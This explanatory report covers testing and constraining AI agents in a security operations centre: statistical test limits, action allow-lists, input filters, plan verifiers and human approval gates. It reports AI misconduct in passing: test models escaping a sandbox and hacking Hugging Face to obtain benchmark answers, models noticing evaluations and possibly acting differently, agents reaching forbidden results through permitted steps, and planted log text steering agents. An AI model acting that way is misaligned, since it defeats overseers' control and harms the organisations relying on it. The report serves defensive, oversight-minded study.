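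*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a customer support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday. By Wednesday, the provider has silently updated the model and the agent sends only 71% to the right team. The company learns of the drop from complaints.

A SOC can bring some of this under its own change control. It can pay for a dated model version, record the version with each decision, and treat a new version as it would a new playbook, with the agent going back to only recommending actions until the new version passes the tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping the ability to return to a version known to behave well. With a hosted model, that works only until the provider retires the old version, so the company also needs a fallback that it controls, such as the old playbook or an analyst's approval for every lockout.

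### How teams test playbooks

Splunk advises authors to debug a playbook until it takes the actions they expect, then save it and enable it for live events. Splunk's debugger runs the playbook against a chosen event, but can't run a playbook that is already active. It logs the inputs and outputs of every step and, according to Splunk, finishes with a status of SUCCESS or FAILURE. That status doesn't show whether the playbook took the right branch, so the author has to check the log.

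For a dry run, the author can switch on Safe Mode, which stops the playbook from taking any action that changes a system. She can then see which accounts it would have disabled. In Splunk, each connected app defines which of its actions only read data, so the protection presumably depends on the apps labelling them correctly. Early design slides for the CACAO standard, from OASIS (2019), also called for dry runs and written steps for backing out of a response.

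A team can also write a test for each path. Once each of the three lookups in the Leeds playbook can return yes, no or "no answer", there are 27 cases. The case that leads to containment splits into four, because the account may be ordinary, or it may be critical and the analyst may approve, refuse or not reply. Thirty tests therefore cover every path, and the team could write them in a day or two.

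These tests show that the playbook does what its writers intended, but not that they intended the right thing or that the log platform's field names will stay the same. OASIS notes that most playbooks from other organisations need some changes before they work in a new environment. Exercises catch some of what path tests miss. Stevens and colleagues ran unannounced exercises in a working SOC, which led the team to redesign playbooks that its own staff had written.

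The company can also do a dry run with an agent by replacing the tools that disable accounts and isolate machines with substitutes that record each request and change nothing. But an agent reacts to what it finds after each action. If the substitute reports success and the agent then sees the intruder still reading mail, it may conclude that disabling the account wasn't enough and ask to isolate the laptop. From then on, the dry run no longer resembles a real incident. A full replica of the network avoids this problem but costs much more.

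The replica also has to be isolated from live systems. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate described an OpenAI test in which models working on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution. They had reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI was hosting. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and a SOC agent handling a login alert has little reason to do anything similar. Still, a SOC can't assume that an agent will stay inside a test network just because it has been instructed to.

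### One run per path

The team can learn a great deal about a playbook from a single test because the software does the same thing whenever the lookups return the same answers. If the playbook correctly sends one login from a familiar country on an unknown phone to the analysts' queue, it will send every such login there, barring a fault in another system, so repeating the test would add nothing.

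Nobody can list every path an agent might take, and each run is only one sample from many possible runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the result to a flaky test, one that passes and then fails although nobody has changed the software. Programmers normally treat a flaky test as a defect to fix, but here the variation is a property of the agent itself.

Suppose the team runs its agent once on each of the 30 cases it wrote for the playbook, and the agent has an independent 5% chance of making the wrong decision in each. It will pass all 30 about one time in five. A manager who sees 30 passes could reasonably think she has the same evidence that she had for the playbook, but an agent that wrongly locks out one traveller in 20 could also pass every test.

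Path testing still works for the program around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records everything unpredictable in an agent's run, including the model's responses and the tools' results. Developers can then replay some of those records while running other parts live with new code. Suppose the model once issued a command to disable a critical account without approval, and the program executed it. The team can add a check, replay the same command, and confirm that the new code blocks it. Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures with simulated model responses. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. A full replay also gave identical results 20 times without calling a model. Because the model's responses are replayed rather than generated, such a test can't reveal what commands a new model would issue.

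### How many clean runs are enough

To learn about the model's decisions, the team has to run it many times. Suppose it tests the agent on n harmless logins and the agent locks out nobody. If the true rate of wrong lockouts is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

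If the true rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one wrong lockout more than 95% of the time. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong lockouts at that rate in 10,000 harmless logins |
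|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 runs without a mistake only 22% of the time. If it makes one mistake, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

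If a team edits the instructions after a mistake, rerunning only the failed case and adding it to the earlier count isn't enough, because the edit can affect any decision and the earlier runs tested a different version. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that some version passes by luck. If a team tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 clean runs.

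The cost of running the model varies widely. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 to $45,000. The 7,605 runs in his own experiments, on simpler tasks, cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. People's time may well be the larger expense, because somebody has to label each test incident with the right response. At 15 minutes per incident, 3,000 incidents take 750 hours. Measuring how often a playbook's decisions are right in practice would require the same labels, although running 3,000 old alerts through a playbook takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

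A team doesn't have to fix the number of test runs in advance. An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 96% chance of failing at least once in its first 30 runs, so a team can often reject a bad agent after few runs. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way, and reports that it needed 78% fewer runs than a test with a fixed number. He also allows a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell. A SOC will probably see that verdict quite often.

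Comparing two versions also takes many runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is about right if the team already knows that the old version succeeded 90% of the time. If the team has to measure the old version too, it needs about 220 runs of each.

### When the calculation fails

The 3/n rule requires independent runs, and running one incident many times doesn't provide them. If the agent handles the Lisbon login correctly 300 times, the team has learned only how it handles that login. If the team instead runs 30 incidents ten times each, and the agent always makes the same decision on a given incident, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then 10%, not 1%.

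*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions come from, which is more uncertain. In one example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables and one about logic. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question than when repeating a logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. If incidents resemble the table questions in this respect, a SOC would learn more from testing an agent on new incidents than from rerunning old ones.

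The test incidents also have to resemble the ones the agent will meet. A SOC's archive is a biased sample, because analysts write up attacks carefully and close most harmless alerts with a word or two. If 1% of live alerts are of a kind missing from the tests, and the agent gets all of those wrong, it could pass any number of tests and still fail on that 1%. An average can also hide failures in the most important cases. Three hundred clean runs on ordinary accounts are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a payroll clerk's account just before payday, so the team would want separate sets for critical accounts and servers, bringing the total to 900 runs at 300 per set.

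Test incidents can also differ from real ones in ways the model detects. NIST (2026) reports, in a study of monitoring AI systems after deployment, that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. An account called "testuser1" on a network with four computers is an obvious clue. Recorded incidents from the company's own systems are harder to recognise as tests.

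Any bound applies only to the model that was tested, so the count restarts when the provider replaces the model. A Copilot Studio customer with a month to evaluate a new version would have to complete about 100 clean runs a day to reach 3,000. Running that many is easy if the team has already assembled and labelled the incidents, but a team that starts collecting them when the notice arrives will probably run out of time. Changes to other systems can matter too. For example, if the email system starts describing mailbox rules differently, the agent will read text that was not in the tests.

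Finally, the 3/n rule assumes that nobody is choosing the cases. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is reassuring if incidents arrive at random, but an attacker who finds the one log entry that works can send it every day. By that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6's clean record in Shah's 160 runs would put its failure rate below 2%, but Tenet Security's text worked on the model nine times in ten. Even a perfect score on 3,000 ordinary incidents doesn't set a limit on how often a deliberate attack will succeed.

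### Tests that suit agents

Repeated runs are the simplest addition to a SOC's usual tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, which involved either web research or airline customer service. They scored the consistency of each task as

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)².

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Average scores were modest for every model, including ones from 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability did, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models did, however, break the rules of the customer service task less often. A SOC could use the same method, but the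 scores don't transfer because airline refunds differ greatly from containment. Five runs, like Khatchadourian's three reruns, also reveal only severe inconsistency.

The second kind of test, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the action stays the same. In Leeds, the team could put the device name in capitals, reorder the fields in a log entry, or correct the spelling in the help-desk ticket. If the agent disables the account in one version and not in the other, at least one decision was wrong or the case was borderline. The team can spot the problem without knowing the right answer, so these tests take much less work than labelling incidents. Because the agent's decisions can vary by chance, the team would run each version several times and compare how often the agent disables the account.

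The team has to choose its rewordings carefully, because even a small change, such as from "replaced her phone" to "lost her phone", can give the agent a reason for more suspicion. The team can also test changes that should alter the agent's action. For example, if the team moves the employee's account onto the critical list, the agent should ask an analyst before it disables the account.

Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording too, using five paraphrases of each task's instructions. They also made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data they returned. Most models handled the failures and new formats well, but some were much more sensitive to rewording than others. The study scored each model by dividing its success rate after the change by its rate before. An agent could therefore score perfectly even if it failed different tasks after rewording, so a SOC should compare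 decisions incident by incident. It should also include failed searches in its tests, because GPT-4.1 dismissed most attack alerts when its searches returned nothing.

Some rules should hold in every run. For instance, the agent should never disable an account it hasn't looked up. A program can check such rules across thousands of runs, again without labels.

Tests with hostile inputs need a different measure of success. Attackers choose what to send, so the team should employ people to keep trying new text until something works, then work out what damage it could do. If they try for a long time without finding a working attack, that is mildly encouraging. A fixed set of known attacks is useful for confirming that an old weakness hasn't returned. Software that simulates a model's mistakes is a poor substitute for attacking the real agent, as Pandey and Bhujang found when their simulated analyst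 predicted the wrong weaknesses.

The team can also check its tests with mutation testing, in which programmers break a program on purpose to see whether the tests fail. Bhardwaj extends this to an agent's instructions, tools, model and the text in its context. If the team deletes the sentence about critical accounts and the agent still passes every test, the tests probably never checked that rule, or the sentence had no effect.

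After a model change, the team should rerun all these tests. Bhardwaj proposes a cheaper first check, which reduces each run to a few numbers describing behaviour such as which tools the agent used, then compares the numbers from before and after the change. In his experiments, this check detected a change in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail results never detected it. The new behaviour may be an improvement, so people still have to review it.

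### Monitoring in use

Tests before deployment can't reproduce everything that happens in live use, so NIST considers it necessary to monitor systems after deployment as well. In 2025 it held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. Participants complained that monitoring tools and methods lack trusted standards, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial products.

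A SOC can start by monitoring the agent with data it already records. If administrators reverse an unusual number of the agent's lockouts one week, or the agent suddenly reads half as many records before acting, somebody should investigate. But live results accumulate slowly. An agent that disables ten accounts a week takes 30 weeks to reach 300 lockouts, and by then the provider may well have replaced the model. The lockouts are also useful as evidence only if a person has checked each one.

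Missed attacks are harder to monitor than wrong lockouts because no employee calls the help desk about them. The team could reopen a random sample of alerts that the agent closed. If it finds no attacks among 300, it can conclude that fewer than 1% of closed alerts were attacks. But if attacks cause only one alert in 1,000, the share would be below 1% even if the agent closed every alert it received. To measure how often the agent misses attacks, the SOC has to stage some, preferably without telling the people who supervise the agent.

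### What six national agencies advise

The most authoritative official advice on this is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The US agency wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers agents in general, including those that approve purchases or answer customers, so a SOC has to adapt it to incident response.

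The agencies advise organisations to test agents throughout development, using scenarios that reflect realistic threats and include unusual cases. The tests should vary the agent's level of autonomy, its tools, its model, the presence of other agents and the time of the test. The agencies also suggest drawing several responses to the same prompt and selecting the best, to show everything the agent can do. For an agent with response authority, the worst response is at least as informative as the best. Before deployment, people should attack the agent in an isolated environment, and afterwards the organisation should keep checking whether it can get around its safeguards.

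The agencies acknowledge that current testing methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also caution that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

Their advice on oversight depends less on predicting what the agent will do. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An instruction such as "ask an analyst if the case seems serious" is therefore not enough on its own, because the model would be judging what is serious. People should be able to watch the agent and interrupt it, and the agent should stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. Any request to delete logs should wait for a human reviewer. Organisations should widen an agent's autonomy in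 stages and reduce it again after failures.

The agencies want written policies that define who is legally accountable, who owns the risk and who is responsible for errors. They point out that an agent may act differently when given identical prompts, and that when several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake. For investigations, they recommend safety-engineering methods that examine how people, software and procedures interacted, as well as which component failed. Investigators reviewing a wrong lockout in Leeds would then also ask why the help desk's knowledge of the new phone never reached the people who set the agent's limits.

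The agencies don't specify how many test runs are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and limiting damage over efficiency, until methods and standards mature. The company in Leeds would have to set its own separate figures for ordinary accounts, critical accounts and servers. The manager accountable for the agent should write them down before the tests begin, because it is easy to decide afterwards that three wrong lockouts in 300 were acceptable.

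## Fixed rules around an agent's decisions

The manager can control which of her agent's decisions take effect, even though testing can't show what it will do in every case. The program between the model and the company's systems is ordinary code, so her team can review and test it like a playbook. If that program blocks every request to disable a critical account, text planted by an attacker can't make the agent disable the account unless the agent has another way to reach it.

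### A closed list of actions

With a closed action list, people choose which actions the agent may request, and the program rejects anything else. As with a playbook, a reviewer can see everything the system could do to a machine or an account, but the list doesn't show when the system will act or which machines or accounts it will target.

The system that Koutidis and colleagues described in October 2026 has six entries on its list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template. The model never writes a command. It returns an intent, which is the name of an action plus an argument such as an address, and the system then does the following:

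1. It checks that the intent is on the list.
2. It checks that the argument has the right form.
3. It puts the argument into a command template that people wrote for the machine's operating system.
4. It scans the finished command for forbidden programs and for characters that could smuggle in a second command.

A small program on the affected machine then runs the command. On a Linux machine, an intent to block 203.0.113.7 might become `iptables -A INPUT -s 203.0.113.7 -j DROP`. If planted text led the model to supply "203.0.113.7; shutdown now" as the address, the second check would reject it. An attacker who fools the model can therefore influence the action and its target, but can't write commands.

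Koutidis and colleagues tried this on a live system with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model made 41 requests for action, all of which needed manual approval, and nobody approved any. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 requests would have blocked the right address, including one prompted by an alert with planted text. The other two attacks exposed two failures.

In one case, an intruder had opened a remote command session. The model rightly issued a request to kill a process, but it took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The system would have rejected the request because the target wasn't in the form of a process number. In the other case, an intruder was using a valid account. The model sent four requests to block the intruder's address but never sent one to disable the account.

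Koutidis and colleagues count both failures as contained, and neither request would have done much damage. But the first intruder would have kept the command session, and the second could have signed in again from another address. The system also caught the wrong process only because the target had the wrong form, and it would have accepted another process's number.

### A filter for hostile input

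The same system uses NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, to filter what the model reads and writes. Without the filter, the model detected 50 of 200 hostile inputs (25.0%). With it, the system detected 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

The researchers took most of the hostile inputs from general collections of requests that a chatbot should refuse, and embedded them in log entries. They further disguised 50 of the 200 inputs in ways suited to a SOC, such as encoded text or lookalike letters. Unlike a request for criminal instructions, a forged bulletin about payroll thieves doesn't look out of place in a server log, but the collection has no category for false explanations. The 94.5% is therefore weak evidence about the attacks that fooled Pasquini and colleagues' agents.

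The filter also raised the median delay from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a request that passes needs three consecutive model calls to screen the input, answer it and screen the answer. If the Leeds agent made 15 such requests, the delays would add up to about three and a half minutes. The researchers used a single desktop-class machine, so faster hardware would shorten the delay. When they added a smaller model to decide which inputs needed the full filter, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

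This filter is itself a language model, so it restores none of a playbook's properties, but it does make some attacks less likely to succeed. It could also give intruders a new way to hide, because the main model never sees a blocked entry. If the SOC took no action on blocked entries, an intruder could plant an obvious instruction in each log entry to make the filter discard the evidence. Every blocked entry should therefore go to an analyst.

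### Checks on the target

Limiting an agent to a short list of actions doesn't prevent it from choosing the wrong machine. In Barnes's simulation, the agents could contain the attack in only three ways, and GPT-5.2 still acted against something harmless in most episodes, always through a valid request.

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a program that looks up each target in the company's records before it allows, blocks or escalates an agent's action. An asset register gives every machine a tier, with the most critical in Tier 0. The main rule blocks any disruptive action against a Tier 0 machine, whatever the agent's reasons, and the program treats an unlisted machine as Tier 0. Other rules depend on maintenance windows and change tickets, or limit how many disruptive actions the agent may take in a given period.

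Fixed rules around an agent's decisions let a reviewer settle some questions for every case at once, as she could with a playbook. For example, she can establish that the agent will never isolate the server that handles everyone's logins.

Addington tested the idea in February 2026 on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times with a GPT-4 agent. A second version checked only the format of the agent's requests.

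| | No checks | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats handled correctly | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong actions on harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong actions on planted text and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Checking the format hardly helped, but looking up the target and its circumstances did. Agent-Lock also refused 6% of the valid actions, however. The zeros come from only 30 different incidents. Even if those were a fair sample, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 10%.

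Addington also proves that Agent-Lock can't disrupt a Tier 0 machine, assuming that the tiers are correct and an attacker manipulates only one log record at a time. The first assumption is hard to meet. If the register in Leeds still lists the payroll server as an ordinary file server, the program will let the agent isolate it two days before payday. Even when the tiers are correct, an intruder who reaches a Tier 0 machine is safe from automatic isolation.

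### SOCpilot's verifier

The checks so far handle one action at a time. A verifier can also check a whole plan, including the order of its steps. Barbieri and colleagues built one for SOCpilot, their experiment on 200 real incidents, in which as many as 87% of one model's plans broke the SOC's policy. It has three types of rule:

- A mandatory rule requires an action when the telemetry matches a stated pattern. If the action is missing, the verifier inserts it.
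- An ordering rule requires one action before another. If the earlier action is missing, the verifier inserts it.
- An approval rule requires evidence that a person approved the action. If there is none, the verifier removes the action.

In one example, a plan has a single step, restoring a machine. One rule requires the SOC to collect evidence first, because the restoration can destroy that evidence. Another rule requires approval for the restoration.

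```
Proposed plan:            restore host
After the ordering rule:  collect evidence, restore host
After the approval rule:  collect evidence
```

The verifier records each violation and its repair. It always treats the same plan the same way, and a reviewer can work out the result from the rules. The step from plan to action is therefore as consistent and fully logged as it is in a playbook, though the model's step from incident to plan is not.

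The verifier removed all 466 unapproved restorations and isolations from the 800 plans. It changed 56% of the plans and left no violations of the active rules. Only the approval rules applied to these incidents. The mandatory and ordering repairs worked in a separate check with a larger set of rules, but the 200 incidents provide no evidence of how useful those repairs are.

The verifier deleted every action that broke an approval rule, which guaranteed zero violations. An empty plan would also score zero. If ransomware were encrypting the payroll server and the agent proposed isolating it without approval, the verifier would remove that step. The remaining plan would comply with the policy, but the ransomware would keep encrypting the server. The worked example has a milder form of the same problem, since it ends with the evidence collected but the machine still unrepaired.

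A verifier also can't correct a mistake that no rule covers. The policy had no rule about resetting administrator passwords, so the verifier ignored all 515 resets that the analysts had recorded but the models had left out, whether or not they were needed.

Barbieri and colleagues reported that no plan lost a step the analysts had taken. This is reassuring but not surprising, because any isolation the analysts had carried out already counted as approved.

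### Agents that choose or draft playbooks

Limiting an agent to approved playbooks makes its actions more predictable, because the team can review and test every sequence of steps in advance. But the agent still picks the target, so it can run a well-tested playbook on the wrong laptop.

An agent has more freedom when it drafts the response. Roy and Singh's AgentSOC assembles each draft from fixed actions and checks it against limits on business impact, dependencies between systems, and compliance rules. Execution starts as a dry run, with a log and a way to reverse each step. The fixed actions and checks restore limits on what a draft can contain, but a person reads the draft before execution only if the checks send it to an analyst.

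Roy and Singh demonstrated this in only one scenario, on a simulated network of 50 nodes. The model proposed three explanations, one of them harmless, and a fixed check discarded the harmless one because the network map showed no service or task that could account for the activity. The check was right, since the scenario was an attack. In the Leeds case, a similar check would discard the Lisbon conference as an explanation if nobody had included travel in the map.

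An agent can also draft playbooks for people to review before future incidents, and some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that models could look for overlooked risks in existing ones. Both uses keep every property of a playbook, but neither helps with an unforeseen attack that is already under way. Calling something a playbook also doesn't guarantee those properties. The survey by Nie and colleagues includes a SOAR system in which a model interprets playbooks written in plain language and chooses branches as results arrive. Staff can read such a playbook, but the model still decides what it means in each case.

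### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Rules that check each action separately can allow actions that are harmful in combination. For example, an agent might disable the payroll clerk's account on Monday and her deputy's on Tuesday. The rules allow both lockouts because neither account is critical while the other works, and on Wednesday nobody can run the payroll. A playbook that handles one alert at a time could also disable both accounts.

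An agent can also reach a forbidden result by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, asks what a refusal means if an agent can find a way around it. If the Leeds agent may not isolate the payroll server but may block addresses, it could get much the same result by blocking the bank, the backup provider and the tax office one after another. This problem is much worse for agents than for playbooks, which follow only the routes written into them.

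*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the filename looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

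The proposed remedy is a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, using the program's records and never the agent's description. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor works well for tracing data, but the payroll lockouts would need a different rule that took into account that the two employees covered for each other.

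Agent-Lock's rule for combinations of actions is cruder. It escalates when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. An agent could take three a minute, or 180 an hour, without triggering it, unless another limit applied. Addington's experiment tested the checks on individual plans, so it doesn't show how well the rules on sequences work.

### Failures to act

Most of these rules can only stop an agent from acting, so an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gave agents one permitted action, a network block, and tested them in 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack. The program would act only if the model returned a report in a fixed format.

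In 13 trials, the program blocked the right connection and contained the attack at the first machine, with no files stolen. In four others, it rejected the model's report as malformed, and in one the model reported finding no malware. The attack ran to completion in all of these five trials, infecting seven machines and stealing four files. In one of the rejected trials, the model produced eight intermediate reports but left the report out of its final answer.

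The trials used three models, and the newest, GPT-5.2, succeeded in all six of its trials, so malformed reports may become rare. But stricter checks give an agent more ways to fail, and during an attack a rejected request can do as much harm as a wrong one.

SOCpilot's mandatory rules can force an action, because the verifier inserts it if it is missing. But writing such a rule requires specifying in advance which telemetry should trigger which action, as in a playbook. It would be sensible to keep the old playbook as a fallback that runs if the agent hasn't returned a valid decision within, say, 90 seconds. In PocketAgents, the successful blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. The fallback would cover only the attacks its authors foresaw.

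### Tight rules and loose rules

These limits suggest a dilemma. A company whose rules settle what the agent will do might as well run a playbook, but rules that leave room for the agent's judgement give no assurance that the judgement is right.

The dilemma doesn't apply to every rule, because a rule can limit one kind of mistake without limiting the other. Suppose the agent may disable an account only when the Leeds playbook's three conditions hold. In one month, 100 logins meet them, of which 80 are attacks and 20 are harmless. The playbook would act on all 100. If the agent correctly spares 15 of the harmless logins but also spares four attacks, the company avoids 15 needless lockouts at the expense of missing those four.

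The manager may not like that trade-off. But even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, the agent couldn't lock out anyone the playbook would have left alone. It could still let in all 80 attackers, so the rule limits only wrongful lockouts, not missed attacks.

She could also reverse the arrangement. The playbook runs as before, and the agent may only end sessions on other accounts, up to a fixed number an hour. The agent then can't make the company miss an attack the playbook would have caught, and the worst it can do is make some employees sign in again. In both arrangements the agent does useful work, and the limit on harm doesn't depend on its judgement.

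A related reply is that the agent can investigate freely as long as the rules restrict its actions. Much of an agent's advantage comes from what it can look up, and looking something up, such as a calendar entry, doesn't lock anyone out. Barbieri and colleagues describe a PocketAgents trial in which a server had two connections to the same outside address, one for ordinary monitoring and one controlled by the attacker. The agent examined the processes and ports and blocked only the attacker's connection. A rule based on the address alone would have cut off the monitoring or missed the attack. So an agent with a single permitted action can still be useful, although a playbook that also checked the port could have done the same if someone had thought to write it.

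This reply is largely right, with two qualifications. Investigation can sometimes cause harm, since it exposes the model to planted text, and a lookup in an outside service can send company data to strangers. The rules must also use facts that don't come from the agent. Berroubache's telecom policy fell short because it relied on the agent's own estimate of the traffic affected. Agent-Lock's asset register and Hossain and colleagues' file records are better sources because the agent doesn't write them.

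The dilemma does hold for disruptive actions in unforeseen cases. If an unfamiliar attack reaches the payroll server, a rule that lets the agent isolate the server doesn't ensure that isolating it is right, and a rule that allows isolation only under listed conditions won't cover the attack. The remaining option is to ask a person.

### Approval when there are many requests

With an approval gate, a named person again decides whether to take the particular action. But she has to decide during the incident, based on whatever the agent or the program shows her.

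The usual advice is to require human approval only for the actions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) recommends setting the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action, with a named person accountable and an expiry date. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails may read every mailbox freely, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message.

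How well people judge the requests depends partly on what they see. Hossain and colleagues showed four groups of 20 volunteers different amounts of information and had each volunteer approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
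| Those, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved considerably fewer when the prompt gave more information. Stating the consequence as well reduced approvals further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and these reviewers were fresh and had only 12 decisions to make. They were also unpaid volunteers, not analysts, and an experienced analyst might do better on requests from her own network.

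At 33.2 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 approval requests would take more than nine hours. People who face that many requests tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing their agents' actions because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity regard this approval fatigue as a central weakness of human approval.

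In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less likely to catch one with each further review, until the catch rate falls to one in five. When the program sent all 125 test actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, the share fell to 42%, including some dangerous actions that the program allowed without review.

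That result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people. But it shows how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe and give attackers an opening. If the program escalated most routine actions, an attacker who hid one harmful request among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. In a SOC, an attacker could easily generate the harmless requests by setting off false alerts.

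SOCpilot's verifier has a setting that sends unapproved actions to an analyst instead of removing them. With that setting, more than half of the 800 plans would have needed an analyst's review. That workload is another reason to require approval only for lockouts and actions on servers. The company in Leeds can test whether its analysts catch harmful requests by mixing in a few, with execution switched off, and counting how many they refuse.
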